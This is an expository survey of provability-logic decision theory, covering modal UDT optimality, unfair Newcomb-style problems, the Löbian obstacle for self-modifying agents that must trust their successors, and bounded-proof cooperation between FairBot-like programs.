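Optimality is hopeless in worlds like this, even if they contain no malice. Let World 1 give the good outcome exactly when PA proves that the agent takes action 1, and let World 2 do the same for action 2. An agent that always takes action 1 succeeds in World 1, and one that always takes action 2 succeeds in World 2. No modal decision procedure succeeds in both:

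1. At stage 0 of the stage calculation, every □ statement is true.
2. The procedure's formulas mention the world only inside a □, so at stage 0 it makes the same move in both worlds. Say it takes action 1.
3. PA proves a sentence only if it is true at every stage. So PA doesn't prove that the procedure takes action 2 in World 2, and the procedure fails there.

### Modal UDT

Modal UDT is Slepnev's version of UDT in provability logic. Like Soares and Fallenstein's agent, it tries the best outcome first:

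```
for each outcome j, from best to worst:
    for each action i, in a fixed order:
        if PA proves "A = i → U = j": return i
return a default action
```

In the five-and-ten problem, the best outcome is 10. Suppose the agent checks the actions in the less favourable order, first whether PA proves that taking the 5 yields 10, then whether it proves that taking the 10 does.

| Stage | □(A = 5 → U = 10) | □(A = 10 → U = 10) | Agent takes |
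|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | 5 |
| 1 | false | true | 10 |
| 2 | false | true | 10 |

At stage 0 everything is provable, so the agent acts on its first test and takes the 5. It gets 5, so "A = 5 → U = 10" is false at that stage, and the first □ statement is false from stage 1 on. The agent then takes the 10. The order of the outcomes is essential because searching for the best outcome first serves the same purpose as a chicken rule. An agent that started with the worst outcome would find a proof that taking the 5 yields 5, and would take the 5.

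### The optimality theorem

Fallenstein proved that for every provably extensional modal decision problem, there is a true sentence φ of provability logic, with no free variables, such that modal UDT gets the best outcome any agent can get on that problem if it searches for proofs in PA + φ. The choice of φ can depend on the problem.

The proof starts from the fact that, for each action i in an extensional problem, an agent that always takes action i would get a definite outcome f(i). Let φ list these facts for all the actions. Let j* be the best outcome on the list and i* the first action that leads to it.

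1. Every agent takes some action i and gets f(i), so no agent does better than j*.
2. PA + φ proves "A = i* → U = j*". If the agent takes i*, it acts like the agent that always takes i*, so by extensionality it gets the same outcome, and φ gives that outcome as j*.
3. The search therefore stops at this proof if it hasn't stopped earlier.
4. If it stops earlier, it has found a proof that some action i′ leads to an outcome j′ at least as good as j*. The agent takes i′. Since φ is true and PA is sound, it gets j′.
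5. By line 1, j′ can't be better than j*. So in either case the agent gets j*.

Line 4 is why spurious proofs do no harm here. The agent takes the action assumed in whichever proof it acts on, so that proof's premise is true.

An obvious objection is that φ gives the agent the answers. This does no harm in the five-and-ten problem, since PA already proves the payoff of each action, but in a harder problem φ may contain exactly the fact that the agent needed to work out. Paul Christiano suggested a stronger version of the optimality result, and *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves it. For any modal decision procedure T and any provably extensional problem, modal UDT does at least as well as T if it uses a sound system that can prove which action T takes and what outcome T gets.

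The argument is nearly the same. Suppose T takes action i and gets outcome j. If the agent also takes i, it gets j by extensionality, and its system can prove this. So the search ends at that proof or at an earlier one, whose outcome is at least as good. The agent now needs to know only a competitor's outcome, not the outcome of every action.

Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff then removed the need for a special axiom for each problem. Any sentence of provability logic without free variables eventually settles on one truth value, as the moves in a stage table do, so PA+n with a large enough n proves every fact that φ would have supplied. For every provably extensional problem, modal UDT is therefore optimal if it searches in PA+n for a large enough n. According to a comment on the post, the fact about truth values is in Boolos's textbook, and Fallenstein checked that the theorem should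 also hold for a version of modal UDT that uses the chicken rule.

I think this form answers most of the complaint. Assumptions that formal systems are consistent are general, and nobody has to tailor them to the payoffs. But someone still has to choose n, and the theorem doesn't give the agent a way to tell when n is large enough.

### A fair problem that defeats a given procedure

*Problematic Problems for TDT* also contains problems that look fair. In one, the payoff depends only on which boxes an agent takes, yet a TDT agent does worse than an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT). A truthful predictor announces that it has already simulated a TDT agent facing the same problem. It put 1,000,000 in the opaque box if the simulated agent took only that box, and left the box empty otherwise. The second box holds 1,000 as usual. A TDT agent reasons that its choice must match the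 simulated one, so it takes only the opaque box and gets 1,000,000. A CDT agent treats the contents of the boxes as fixed, so it takes both and gets 1,001,000.

Another of these problems makes the gap much larger. The predictor puts 1,000,000 in whichever of ten boxes a simulated TDT agent is least likely to pick, and breaks ties by choosing the lowest-numbered box. The TDT agent can do no better than pick each box with equal probability, which gives it a 10% chance of getting the money. Any other agent can work out that the boxes are tied and take box 1, which holds the money.

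Some readers replied that TDT doesn't face the same problem as the others, because only a TDT agent has to consider that it may be the simulation. One of them imagined two programs, Alice and Bob, that differ only in a code comment. If the predictor reveals that it simulated Alice, Bob can rule out being the simulation and take both boxes. The contributor who had posed the problems objected that programs that distinguish themselves so finely might stop cooperating with each other in the prisoner's dilemma, like two CliqueBots that differ by a space. The contributor also objected that each version of TDT would still fail on the problem that simulates exactly that version.

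Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, constructs a counterexample that can be adapted to any decision theory. An agent may take one of two boxes but not both. The transparent box holds 1,000. The opaque box is empty if the theory being tested permits taking it, and otherwise holds 2,000. If the theory permits only the opaque box, its followers get nothing, while an agent that takes the transparent box gets 1,000. If it permits only the transparent box, its followers get 1,000, while an agent that takes the opaque box gets 2,000. If it permits both, the opaque box is empty, so a follower may get nothing, while an agent that takes the transparent box is sure to get 1,000.

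We can put modal UDT, searching for proofs in PA, into Skalse's problem. The box depends on what modal UDT does in a problem that contains the box, but the procedure still has a definite action by the fixed-point theorem. That action is a fixed fact about arithmetic, the same no matter who is choosing, so the problem is provably extensional.

When modal UDT itself is choosing, it never gets 2,000, because the opaque box is empty if modal UDT takes it. So if PA proves that a box pays 2,000, it also proves that the agent doesn't take that box. Here the agent tests the transparent box first.

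| Stage | □(transparent → 2,000) | □(opaque → 2,000) | Agent takes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | transparent | 1,000 |
| 1 | false | true | opaque | 0 |
| 2 | false | false | transparent | 1,000 |
| 3 | false | false | transparent | 1,000 |

From stage 2 on, the agent has no proof that either box pays 2,000, but it has a proof that the transparent box pays 1,000, so it takes the transparent box. The opaque box therefore holds 2,000, and a program that always takes the opaque box gets 2,000.

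This is consistent with the optimality theorem, which guarantees that some PA+n is strong enough for each problem, in this case PA+2. The table shows that the first agent takes the transparent box from stage 2 onward, so PA+2 proves that the opaque box holds 2,000. A modal UDT agent that searches in PA+2 finds this proof. Because PA+2 is sound, the agent can't first find a proof that the transparent box pays 2,000, since it would act on that proof and get only 1,000. So it takes the opaque box and gets 2,000. But we can then build a new problem around the PA+2 agent that only a stronger agent will solve, and no single n works for every problem. Similarly, each stronger FairBot could cooperate with more of the WaitFairBot programs, but none could cooperate with all of them.

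The problem therefore does not meet the requirement that the agent's axioms be enough to prove the outcome of each action. It satisfies extensionality, but that guarantees only that each action has one outcome, not that the outcome is easy to prove. The agent that wins in PA+2 uses the same decision rule as the one that loses in PA, so the loss comes from a lack of knowledge rather than a fault in the rule.

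### Should such problems count as unfair?

Skalse considers excluding the problem as unfair but finds no obvious principle for doing so. The problem isn't unwinnable, and it doesn't check which theory the agent follows. Someone could set it up without knowing who will face it. The boxes also have the same contents for everyone, so CDT can't be defended as it often is in Newcomb's problem, by arguing that people who take one box do better only because they were offered better options.

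Another reply is that two agents face the same problem only if they assign the same probabilities to everything when they choose. An agent that knows it follows the criticized theory draws different conclusions about its options than an agent that knows it doesn't, so on this view the comparison is invalid. Skalse thinks this reply could work but notes that it would also disqualify many comparisons in Newcomb's problem, where agents who know their own theory can work out what they will do and therefore what is in the opaque box.

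Skalse also discusses the reply that the losing theory recommends the right choice. If it recommended the opaque box, its followers would get nothing, so 1,000 is the most they can get. But the agent that takes the opaque box isn't making a mistake either, so what is rational would depend on which theory an agent already follows. Skalse suspects this amounts to saying that the two agents face different problems.

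A reader of *Problematic Problems for TDT* described a case in which an agent does as well as it can but still earns less than another agent. The predictor flips a fair coin and simulates a CDT agent on heads or a TDT agent on tails. It puts 1,000,000 in the opaque box if the simulated agent took only that box. The TDT agent takes only the opaque box, so it gets 1,000,000 on tails and nothing on heads, or 500,000 on average. The CDT agent also takes the other box, which holds 1,000, so it gets 1,001,000 on tails and 1,000 on heads, or 501,000 on average. The TDT agent would do worse by copying the CDT agent, because the opaque box would then always be empty and each agent would get 1,000.

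I find this the most useful reply to what Fallenstein called the evil problems. A theory's payoff may be lower than a competitor's because the competitor benefits from the theory's good behaviour. Extensionality compares agents within a fixed world, but it doesn't cover how the world would have differed if the procedure had given another output. We need that comparison too to judge the procedure itself, which brings back the difficulty of defining what would have happened.

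### When more computing power hurts

Gary Drescher described "agent simulates predictor", a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has much more computing power than the predictor. The world in this problem is not designed to defeat a particular procedure. The agent can work out what the predictor did, treats the result as fixed, and takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this by more general reasoning, so it leaves the opaque box empty.

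*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) gives a formal version. The predictor searches for proofs up to length N in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to prove that PA is sound. It fills the opaque box if it finds a proof that the agent takes only that box. The agent is modal UDT, which can search proofs of any length but only in PA, whose axioms are weaker. It looks first for a proof that some action yields 1,001,000, then 1,000,000, 1,000 and 0.

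1. The predictor's search is finite, so PA can trace it and prove whether the opaque box is full.
2. Suppose it is full. PA then proves that taking both boxes pays 1,001,000, so the agent acts on a proof of that payoff. PA is sound, so the action must really pay 1,001,000, which means the agent takes both.
3. Suppose it is empty. No action pays more than 1,000, so the agent finds no proof of a higher payoff, since it would act on one and get that payoff. It then finds a proof of 1,000, which only taking both boxes pays, so it takes both.
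4. ZFC proves that PA is sound, so it can prove lines 1 to 3. It concludes that the agent takes both boxes, and for large N the proof is shorter than N.
5. The predictor finds the proof and leaves the opaque box empty. The agent gets 1,000.

In the same world, a one-line program that always takes the opaque box gets 1,000,000, because the predictor easily proves what it does.

The result reverses if the predictor instead searches all PA proofs and the agent searches ZFC proofs up to length N. The agent then takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does, and ZFC can prove this equivalence. One direction holds because PA is sound, and the other because PA can prove the outcome of the agent's finite search. So the agent can prove that taking only the opaque box pays 1,000,000. It can't prove that any action pays 1,001,000, because it would act on that proof and the predictor would have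 been wrong. It therefore takes only the opaque box and gets 1,000,000.

These results don't depend on the limit N. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles*, which credits the idea to Jessica Taylor, replaces the limited search with a provability oracle for ZFC on one side and gives the other side a more powerful oracle, for PA with every true statement of the form "every number n passes this mechanical check" added as an axiom. The agent takes both boxes when it has the more powerful oracle and one box when the predictor has it.

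The optimality theorem doesn't apply to agent simulates predictor because the problem isn't extensional. If two programs both take only the opaque box, but ZFC has a proof of this shorter than N for just one of them, only that one gets the million. Slepnev's program for Newcomb's problem avoids this by running the agent to make the prediction. So whether Newcomb's problem is fair in Fallenstein's sense depends on how the predictor works, which the usual statement of the problem doesn't specify.

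Extensionality works well as a condition for the theorem, but it is too strict as a definition of fairness because it excludes most situations in which agents reason about each other. For example, a prisoner's dilemma against FairBot is non-extensional because FairBot responds to a proof of cooperation rather than to cooperation itself.

A comment on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* raises the possibility that the agent is right to take both boxes here, since PA can't prove that the predictor's system is consistent, but still describes the agent's reasoning as worrying. In the five-and-ten problem, a spurious implication contradicted the correct one, which the chicken rule could detect. Here there is no contradiction to detect, because PA proves that taking only the opaque box pays 0 and doesn't prove that it pays 1,000,000.

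One suggestion is to let the agent consider the length of its own proofs. If it can prove that acting on a long proof leads to 1,000 or 0, it could act on a shorter proof that leads to the million, early enough for the predictor to follow its reasoning. Modal UDT can't do this because it acts on a proof of the highest payoff it can find, however long that proof is.

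## When a program must trust the proofs of its successor

In the agent-simulates-predictor problem, the predictor could foresee the agent's choice because it reasons in ZFC, which proves that whatever PA proves is true. A program needs similar knowledge about its successor's proofs before it can safely hand over its work.

Suppose a program controls the gates of a reservoir, and its goal G is that the reservoir never overflows. It reasons in a formal system S and follows the rule "take action b only if S proves that if I take b, then G". One of its actions is to build a faster program, its successor, and let that program run the gates from then on. The successor follows the same rule but looks for proofs in a system S′. Before it builds the successor, the first program needs a proof in S that doing so leads to G. The natural proof goes like this:

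1. The successor takes an action b only if S′ proves "if the successor takes b, then G". S can prove this from the successor's code.
2. Suppose the successor takes b. Then S′ proves "if the successor takes b, then G".
3. Whatever S′ proves is true. So if the successor takes b, then G.
4. The successor takes b, so G.
5. The same reasoning works for every b, and the successor always takes some action. So building the successor leads to G.

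Line 3 doesn't follow from the successor's code. It requires S to prove □′φ → φ for every sentence φ of the form "if the successor takes b, then G", where □′φ means "S′ proves φ".

The first program could avoid line 3 by simulating the successor exactly, but Yudkowsky warned against this simplification. *Vingean Reflection*, a review by Fallenstein and Soares that MIRI released in January 2015, examines how an agent can reason reliably about its future versions even if they are far more intelligent. The name refers to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

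Line 5 assumes that the successor always finds an action it can approve. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) removes this assumption by giving each program a fallback, a default action for every observation. An untrusted component, the suggester, may propose another action with a proof that this action is at least as good as the fallback. The program checks the proof and uses the fallback if it is invalid.

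Suppose the first program's fallback has an expected payoff of 0.5. Its successor will see high or low water with equal probability, and the successor's fallback pays 0.4 at high water and 0.6 at low water, which also averages 0.5. The first program can therefore approve the successor if it can prove that the successor never does worse than its own fallback. In each case, the successor either uses its fallback or takes an action proved in S′ to be at least as good. If everything provable in S′ is true, the successor gets at least 0.4 at high water and at least 0.6 at low water, which is what the first program needed to prove.

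### The Löbian obstacle

In the simplest plan, the successor uses the same system, so S′ is S. Line 3 then requires S to prove □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, S proves this only if it already proves φ. So S would have to prove in advance, for every action the successor might take, that if the successor takes it, then G holds.

Some of those actions are harmful, such as keeping the gates shut in a flood. In that case, "If the successor keeps the gates shut, then G" is true only if the successor doesn't keep them shut. To prove this without tracing the successor's whole search, S would have to show that the search never produces a proof in favour of keeping the gates shut. But we have seen that a consistent S can't prove of any sentence that it lacks a proof in S.

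Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this problem the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 draft. They used the term "tiling agents" for programs that approve the construction of very similar programs, because the design repeats like a pattern of tiles. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announced the draft, adds that the repeating pattern includes the programs' goals.

The designer could add line 3 to S as an axiom. We can use the diagonal lemma to write a system that has □φ → φ as an axiom for every φ, where □ means provability in that same system. But by Löb's theorem, that system proves every φ, so it is inconsistent.

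In Fallenstein and Soares's model, doing nothing counts as an action, and an identical program then makes the next decision. A program that can't approve an identical successor therefore can't use this argument to justify leaving its code unchanged either.

The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the rewrite is better. Suppose the rewrite has a faster proof checker. The new version would examine more proofs, so the old one has to show that none of them will mislead it. The machine also has to compare the rewrite with staying the same. If it stayed the same, it would still be a Gödel machine, and its proof system can't rule out its own inconsistency. With an inconsistent system, the machine might accept a proof of anything, and by luck it could adopt the best possible policy. Fallenstein and Soares point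 out that the machine therefore can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than not rewriting.

### A chain of weaker systems

Löb's theorem prevents S from trusting itself in this way, but S can trust a weaker system. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss a repair based on this. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom "if T₀ proves φ, then φ" for every φ. Let T₂ be T₁ plus the same axioms about T₁, and so on. Every system in this chain is consistent if ZFC remains consistent when we add an axiom that a certain very large infinite set exists.

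A program that reasons in T₇ can now approve a successor that reasons in T₆, because line 3 is one of its axioms. The T₆ program can approve a T₅ program, and so on down to T₀. The T₀ program has no axiom that lets it trust another system of this kind, so the chain allows only seven rewrites. Yudkowsky compared the systems' declining strength to the shortening of telomeres, the ends of chromosomes, as cells divide.

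Starting with a stronger system delays the end of the chain but doesn't prevent it. We can combine the axioms of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on into one system, T_ω. A program using T_ω can build a successor that uses any Tₙ, such as T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, but that choice sets the maximum number of further rewrites. Even if we continue the construction beyond T_ω, every descending path is finite.

The successor may still be more capable in practice, because it can have faster hardware and better search methods. But it has to give up some of the mathematics its parent accepted, even if the only other change is a faster proof checker. The chain also doesn't explain why a designer who trusts T₇ should want a machine that gradually stops trusting it.

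### Putting off the button

Fallenstein and Soares use the procrastination paradox to show the danger of letting a program trust itself in some way that gets around Löb's theorem. An agent wants a certain button to get pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step.

Let pressing the button now be worth 1, and let doing nothing be worth whatever the agent's next choice is worth. The fallback is to press. If the agent trusts its own system, it can reason as follows:

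1. Suppose I do nothing now. At the next step, I either press the button or do nothing again.
2. If I press it, the result is worth 1.
3. If I do nothing again, I will have found a proof that doing nothing is at least as good as pressing. Whatever I prove is true, so the result is worth at least 1.
4. So doing nothing now is worth at least 1, which is as good as pressing.

The suggester proposes doing nothing, and the agent checks the proof and approves the proposal. The next step is identical, so the agent approves another delay. It never presses the button, even though each proposal came with a proof that the delay would do no harm.

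A system that trusts itself completely is inconsistent, so it could prove anything, including that doing nothing is good, without this argument. But the argument requires only enough trust in a later self, and versions of it have defeated other attempts to avoid the Löbian obstacle, including one that replaces proofs with probabilities.

An agent that reasons in ZFC throughout presses the button immediately, because line 3 doesn't follow in ZFC. The Löbian obstacle therefore keeps this agent from delaying forever, and any repair must let agents approve good successors while still preventing endless delay.

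The chain from T₇ to T₀ passes this test. A T₇ agent may leave the button to a T₆ agent, which may leave it to a T₅ agent, and so on down to a T₀ agent, which has to press it. The delays are harmless because the button still gets pressed.

### Trusting the next system about some statements

Fallenstein (2013) found an infinite sequence of sound systems in which T₀ trusts T₁, T₁ trusts T₂, and so on. Each system proves the next one consistent, so in that sense the systems still get weaker. Fallenstein and Soares consider the sequence more promising than a finite chain because an agent can use it to justify rewrites indefinitely.

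The drawback is that each system trusts the next one only about statements of the form "for every number ℓ, this mechanical check succeeds". "The AI does not destroy the world by time ℓ, for every ℓ" has this form if the world is computable. "The button gets pressed at some time" doesn't, because it is about the existence of a time rather than about every time.

Goals with payoffs can fit the restriction if later payoffs count for less. Suppose the payoff at step t lies between 0 and 1 and has weight γₜ, where the weights have a finite sum. After the first T steps, later payoffs can add at most the sum of the remaining weights. The claim that one action's total is at least as high as another's then becomes a claim about every finite number of steps. It has the required form if a program can compute the payoffs, the weights and the sum of the weights.

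Soundness rules out endless delay here. If the agents never pressed the button, each would have acted on a proof that waiting was at least as good as pressing. All of those proofs would have false conclusions, but a sound system proves only true statements.

### Do people need proofs like these?

People can't prove that their own reasoning is reliable, but they still make plans for their future selves. A reader of LaVictoire's notes asked whether Löb's theorem means anything more than that you can't prove you aren't insane. He suggested that a program could settle for proving "if my decisions are reliable, then my successor's decisions are reliable", and that this should be enough in practice.

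LaVictoire replied that an agent that assumes its own current system is consistent ends up with an inconsistent system. He warned that such an agent could fall into self-fulfilling prophecies unless someone found a less formal version of the assumption that avoided them.

Another reader thought LaVictoire had answered a different proposal. On this reading, the agent keeps its system S and acts when S proves "if S is consistent, then this action is good". This rule doesn't make S inconsistent, but the agent is then effectively reasoning in S + Con, which is S with the axiom that S is consistent. A successor with the same rule also reasons in S + Con, which can't prove its own consistency. So the same obstacle arises for S + Con, and LaVictoire had already mentioned that PA + Con has the same difficulty as PA.

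None of this explains how people manage. They may rely on confidence that falls short of proof, which they can withdraw later. Whether that would be enough for a machine depends partly on how often it changes itself. One defender of the research considered an emulated human brain that modifies itself a billion times using ordinary judgement. If each change had a one-in-a-million chance of doing serious harm, we would expect a thousand harmful changes. The defender knew of no way to be confident enough without formal proof for most of the changes. This is a good reason to want more than ordinary confidence, but it doesn't show that an agent's proofs about its successors can provide it.

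A designer could also keep part of the machine fixed, such as its learning rule, and let only the rest change. The machine then wouldn't have to approve changes to the fixed part, but the designer would still have to judge whether that part was good enough to keep forever.

### Belief logics that avoid Löb's theorem

Logicians also study belief and knowledge with formulas like those of provability logic. Bφ means "the agent believes φ" and Kφ means "the agent knows φ". Ahrenbach (2024) argues in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* that the standard logics break down once agents can consider sentences about their own beliefs. The proof of Löb's theorem then works for B if B satisfies counterparts of P1 to P3: the agent believes every theorem of the logic, accepts what follows from its beliefs, and believes that it has the beliefs it has.

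The most common logic of belief, KD45, has all three features and also says that the agent never believes a contradiction. Together with self-referential sentences, this produces a contradiction:

1. ⊢ ¬B⊥, because the agent never believes a contradiction.
2. ⊢ B⊥ → ⊥, which is another way of writing line 1.
3. ⊢ B(B⊥ → ⊥), because the agent believes every theorem.
4. ⊢ B⊥, by Löb's theorem for B, which contradicts line 1.

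Ahrenbach proposes two logics without the counterpart of P3, so an agent can believe something without believing that it believes it. In the stronger logic, an agent believes φ only if it doesn't believe that it fails to know φ. The weaker logic requires only that the agent doesn't know that it fails to know φ. Such an agent can believe "if I believe φ, then φ" without having to believe φ.

But Ahrenbach keeps the axiom that knowledge is true and the rule that the agent knows every theorem, and these are enough for a contradiction without P3. Let q be a sentence equivalent to "the agent doesn't know q". If the agent knew q, q would be true, so the agent wouldn't know it. This proves that the agent doesn't know q, which is equivalent to q, so q is a theorem. The agent knows every theorem, so it knows q, which is a contradiction. Philosophers call this the paradox of the knower. Ahrenbach insists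 that a logic for humanlike agents must allow sentences like q, so his logics of knowledge, as they stand, are not safe from this contradiction.

The belief half avoids this argument because beliefs can be false. But it has no rule for approving a successor, and an agent whose beliefs are the theorems of a system like PA can't use the belief half's repair, because provability in PA satisfies P3.

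### Tiling without proofs

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that compare expected payoffs instead of requiring a proof. An agent trusts its later self if it doesn't prefer to modify that self when it has the chance. A property tiles if an agent that has it isn't motivated to change it. The paper describes its results as mathematical sketches.

Their simplest result concerns UDT 1.1, a version of Wei Dai's theory in which the agent chooses a whole policy at once, meaning a response to every possible observation. If payoffs depend only on outward behaviour, then for every policy that includes self-modification, there is one that behaves the same way without it and has the same expected payoff. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself. But it has chosen all its later actions in advance, so it doesn't have to trust a later self whose choices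 it can't predict.

UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, which is closer to the original problem but creates coordination failures. Suppose an agent presses a red or green button twice and forgets the first press before making the second. It always knows which press it is making. It gets 10 for pressing green twice, 5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other press will be red with probability p, the expected value of red is 5p and that of green is 10(1 − p). It therefore prefers red if p is above 2/3, even though two green presses would score higher. Such an agent has a reason to change its own decision rule, so the theorem for UDT 1.0 has to exclude these cases.

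The argument then compares an agent's choice now with one later choice that it could force by modifying itself:

1. Forcing the later choice is worth the same as acting in the same outward way now, given that the later self would make that choice anyway.
2. This is worth no more than the best possible pair of present and later choices.
3. The agent expects to get at least the value of the best pair if its later self makes the later choice in that pair, although the agent doesn't know which choice that is.
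4. The agent knows that its later self uses the same decision rule, and there is no coordination failure, so the later self will make that choice without modification.
5. So the agent has an action now that doesn't modify itself and is worth at least as much.

This comes closer to trust in an unpredictable successor, but line 3 is a strong assumption. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They say the assumption almost violates the principle that an agent shouldn't have to predict its successor. The theorem also lets each modification change only one response.

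A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, replaces line 3 with an estimate that may be wrong by up to ε. This error does not grow through the rest of the argument, so if the other assumptions hold exactly, the agent's preference for modifying itself is at most ε. The paper then argues that an agent that makes similar choices repeatedly can learn from the payoffs, so that its average preference for modifying itself tends to 0. One version of this argument requires the agent to keep trying every combination of choices, though less and less often.

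An average error that tends to 0 still allows occasional large errors. This may be acceptable for choices that an agent can repeat, but a reservoir controller that hands over to a bad successor may not get another chance. The paper acknowledges that an agent that chooses only once can't use the version with continued exploration. It also leaves open what happens when the successor has its own system for estimating probabilities.

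## Limiting how long a proof may be

A reservoir controller has to set its gates before the water arrives, so it can't search for proofs forever. Without a provability oracle, a program that followed FairBot's definition would search forever against DefectBot and never defect. A limit on proof length removes the need for the oracle, because a program can check every text up to a given length and then stop. The oracle is the first idealisation to remove because a program has to halt before it can play at all.

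Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, studied FairBot with a limit on proof length. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call this program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DupocBot(k) cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. CupodBot(k), for "cooperate unless proof of defection", defects if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. Critch counts characters rather than lines because even a three-line proof can contain a line too long to fit on any computer.

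The proof budget k matters even against the simplest opponents. CupodBot(10) can't prove anything about DefectBot in ten characters, so it cooperates and gets 0. With a budget of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, CupodBot finds a proof that DefectBot defects, so it defects too.

### Why two copies seem bound to defect

Suppose DupocBot(k) plays a copy of itself. If k is tiny, both searches fail and both copies defect. A huge k doesn't seem to help. The first copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the second cooperates. Such a proof would apparently have to show that the second copy finds a proof that the first cooperates, and so on without end, which couldn't fit in k characters.

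People also argue that the question looks too hard for any short proof to answer, in which case both searches fail and the answer is defection. When Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, all of them at first gave either the wrong answer or an invalid argument for the right one. Critch and colleagues later asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and about 95% predicted defection after discussing the question in small groups for five minutes.

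Löb's theorem stops the regress when proofs can have any length, but it isn't obvious that it still does when proofs can be no longer than k. The theorem's proof builds proofs about proofs, which get longer at each step, and the program never finds any that are longer than k.

### Löb's theorem with a proof budget

To keep track of the lengths, Critch assumes that the formal system S has these features:

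- S can describe every computable function and can write the number k in about log k characters. In binary, 10¹² takes 40 digits. PA's usual notation, SSS…0, would use more than k characters just to mention k.
- S lets a proof introduce abbreviations.
- If φ → χ has a proof of length a and φ has one of length b, then χ has one of length a + b + c, where c is a constant.
- If "for every k, φ(k)" has a proof, then each φ(k) has a proof whose length grows only with log k.
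- If φ has a proof of length n, then □ₙφ has a proof of length at most E(n). S can also prove this about itself, in the form □ₙφ → □_E(n) □ₙφ.

The function E measures how much longer a proof gets when S has to verify it step by step. Critch thought it reasonable to expect E to be linear in real theorem provers, and Critch and colleagues assume that it is.

Let p(k) be a formula about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows faster than E(c · log k) for every constant c. Critch's theorem is that if

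⊢ for every k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k),

then there is a number k̂ such that

⊢ for every k > k̂, p(k).

The hypothesis requires a single proof that covers every k, because separate proofs for each k could get longer as k grows. The conclusion also has a single proof of fixed length. Applying it to a particular k adds only about log k characters, so for large k the resulting proof fits easily within a budget of k.

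The argument follows the proof of Löb's theorem. It uses two intermediate lengths, g(k) and h(k), chosen so that g(k) outgrows log k, h(k) outgrows E(g(k)), and f(k) outgrows h(k). If E is linear and f(k) = k, we can use g(k) = (log k)² and h(k) = √k.

1. The diagonal lemma, in a version with a parameter, gives a formula ψ(k) such that, for every k, ⊢ ψ(k) ↔ (□_g(k) ψ(k) → p(k)). One proof covers every k.
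2. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of length g(k). If the statement □_g(k) ψ(k) has a proof of length h(k), then joining the two proofs gives a proof of p(k) of length g(k) + h(k), plus a term that grows with log k.
3. For large k, this total is less than f(k), so p(k) follows by the hypothesis of the theorem.
4. The statement □_g(k) ψ(k) does have a proof of length h(k) when k is large, because verifying a proof of length g(k) takes at most E(g(k)) characters.
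5. Lines 2 to 4 prove □_g(k) ψ(k) → p(k) for all large k. By line 1, this is ψ(k).
6. The proof in line 5 has a fixed length. For each large k, ψ(k) therefore has a proof whose length grows only with log k, which is less than g(k). S can prove this too, so ⊢ □_g(k) ψ(k) for all large k.
7. Lines 5 and 6 give p(k) for all large k.

To apply the theorem to DupocBot, let p(k) be "DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy" and let f(k) = k. S can prove from the code that if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, the program finds it and cooperates. The same short argument works for every k, so the theorem's hypothesis holds, and two copies cooperate whenever k > k̂. The proof uses ψ, which refers to its own proof, so it doesn't have to follow the copies through level after level of reasoning, and the regress doesn't arise.

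The same argument, with C and D exchanged, shows that two CupodBots defect against each other when k is large. They get 1 each, while two DupocBots get 2 each, even though CupodBot may look like the nicer program because it never defects against an opponent that cooperates with it.

The players don't have to be copies of each other or have the same budget. Critch also considers programs whose budget increases with the length of the opponent's code, since a proof about a longer program may need to be longer. Any two such programs cooperate with each other if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and if both parameters are large enough. If E is linear, the extra budget only has to grow slightly faster than the length of the opponent's code.

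### A system in which the assumptions are theorems

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) replaces these assumptions with a specific system and checks its results in the proof assistant Lean. Its S is PA with two extra constants, one for cooperating and one for defecting, and an axiom that one constant equals 0 and the other equals 1, without specifying which is which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it, with each symbol counting as one.

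The hardest assumption to replace was that the work of verifying a proof grows linearly with the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues instead prove that this work is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in the length, so doubling the length could multiply the work by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. Critch's argument still works because it only requires verifying proofs whose length is some power of log k, and any power of log k eventually falls below k.

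This may happen only when k is very large. If every constant in the bound were 1, (log₂ k)¹⁶ would stay below k only from about k = 3.5 × 10³² onward. This calculation doesn't establish when two DupocBots start to cooperate, which may be at a much smaller k. But it does show that a proof for "all sufficiently large k" may establish little about programs that anyone could run.

### Exchanging cooperation and defection

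When DupocBot(k) plays CupodBot(k), no statement obviously follows from its own provability, so Critch's theorem doesn't settle the match. If there is no limit on proof length, the stage calculation settles it. The equations are a ↔ □b and b ↔ ¬□¬a, where a is "DupocBot cooperates" and b is "CupodBot cooperates".

| Stage | □b | □¬a | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | C | D |
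| 1 | false | false | D | C |
| 2 | false | false | D | C |

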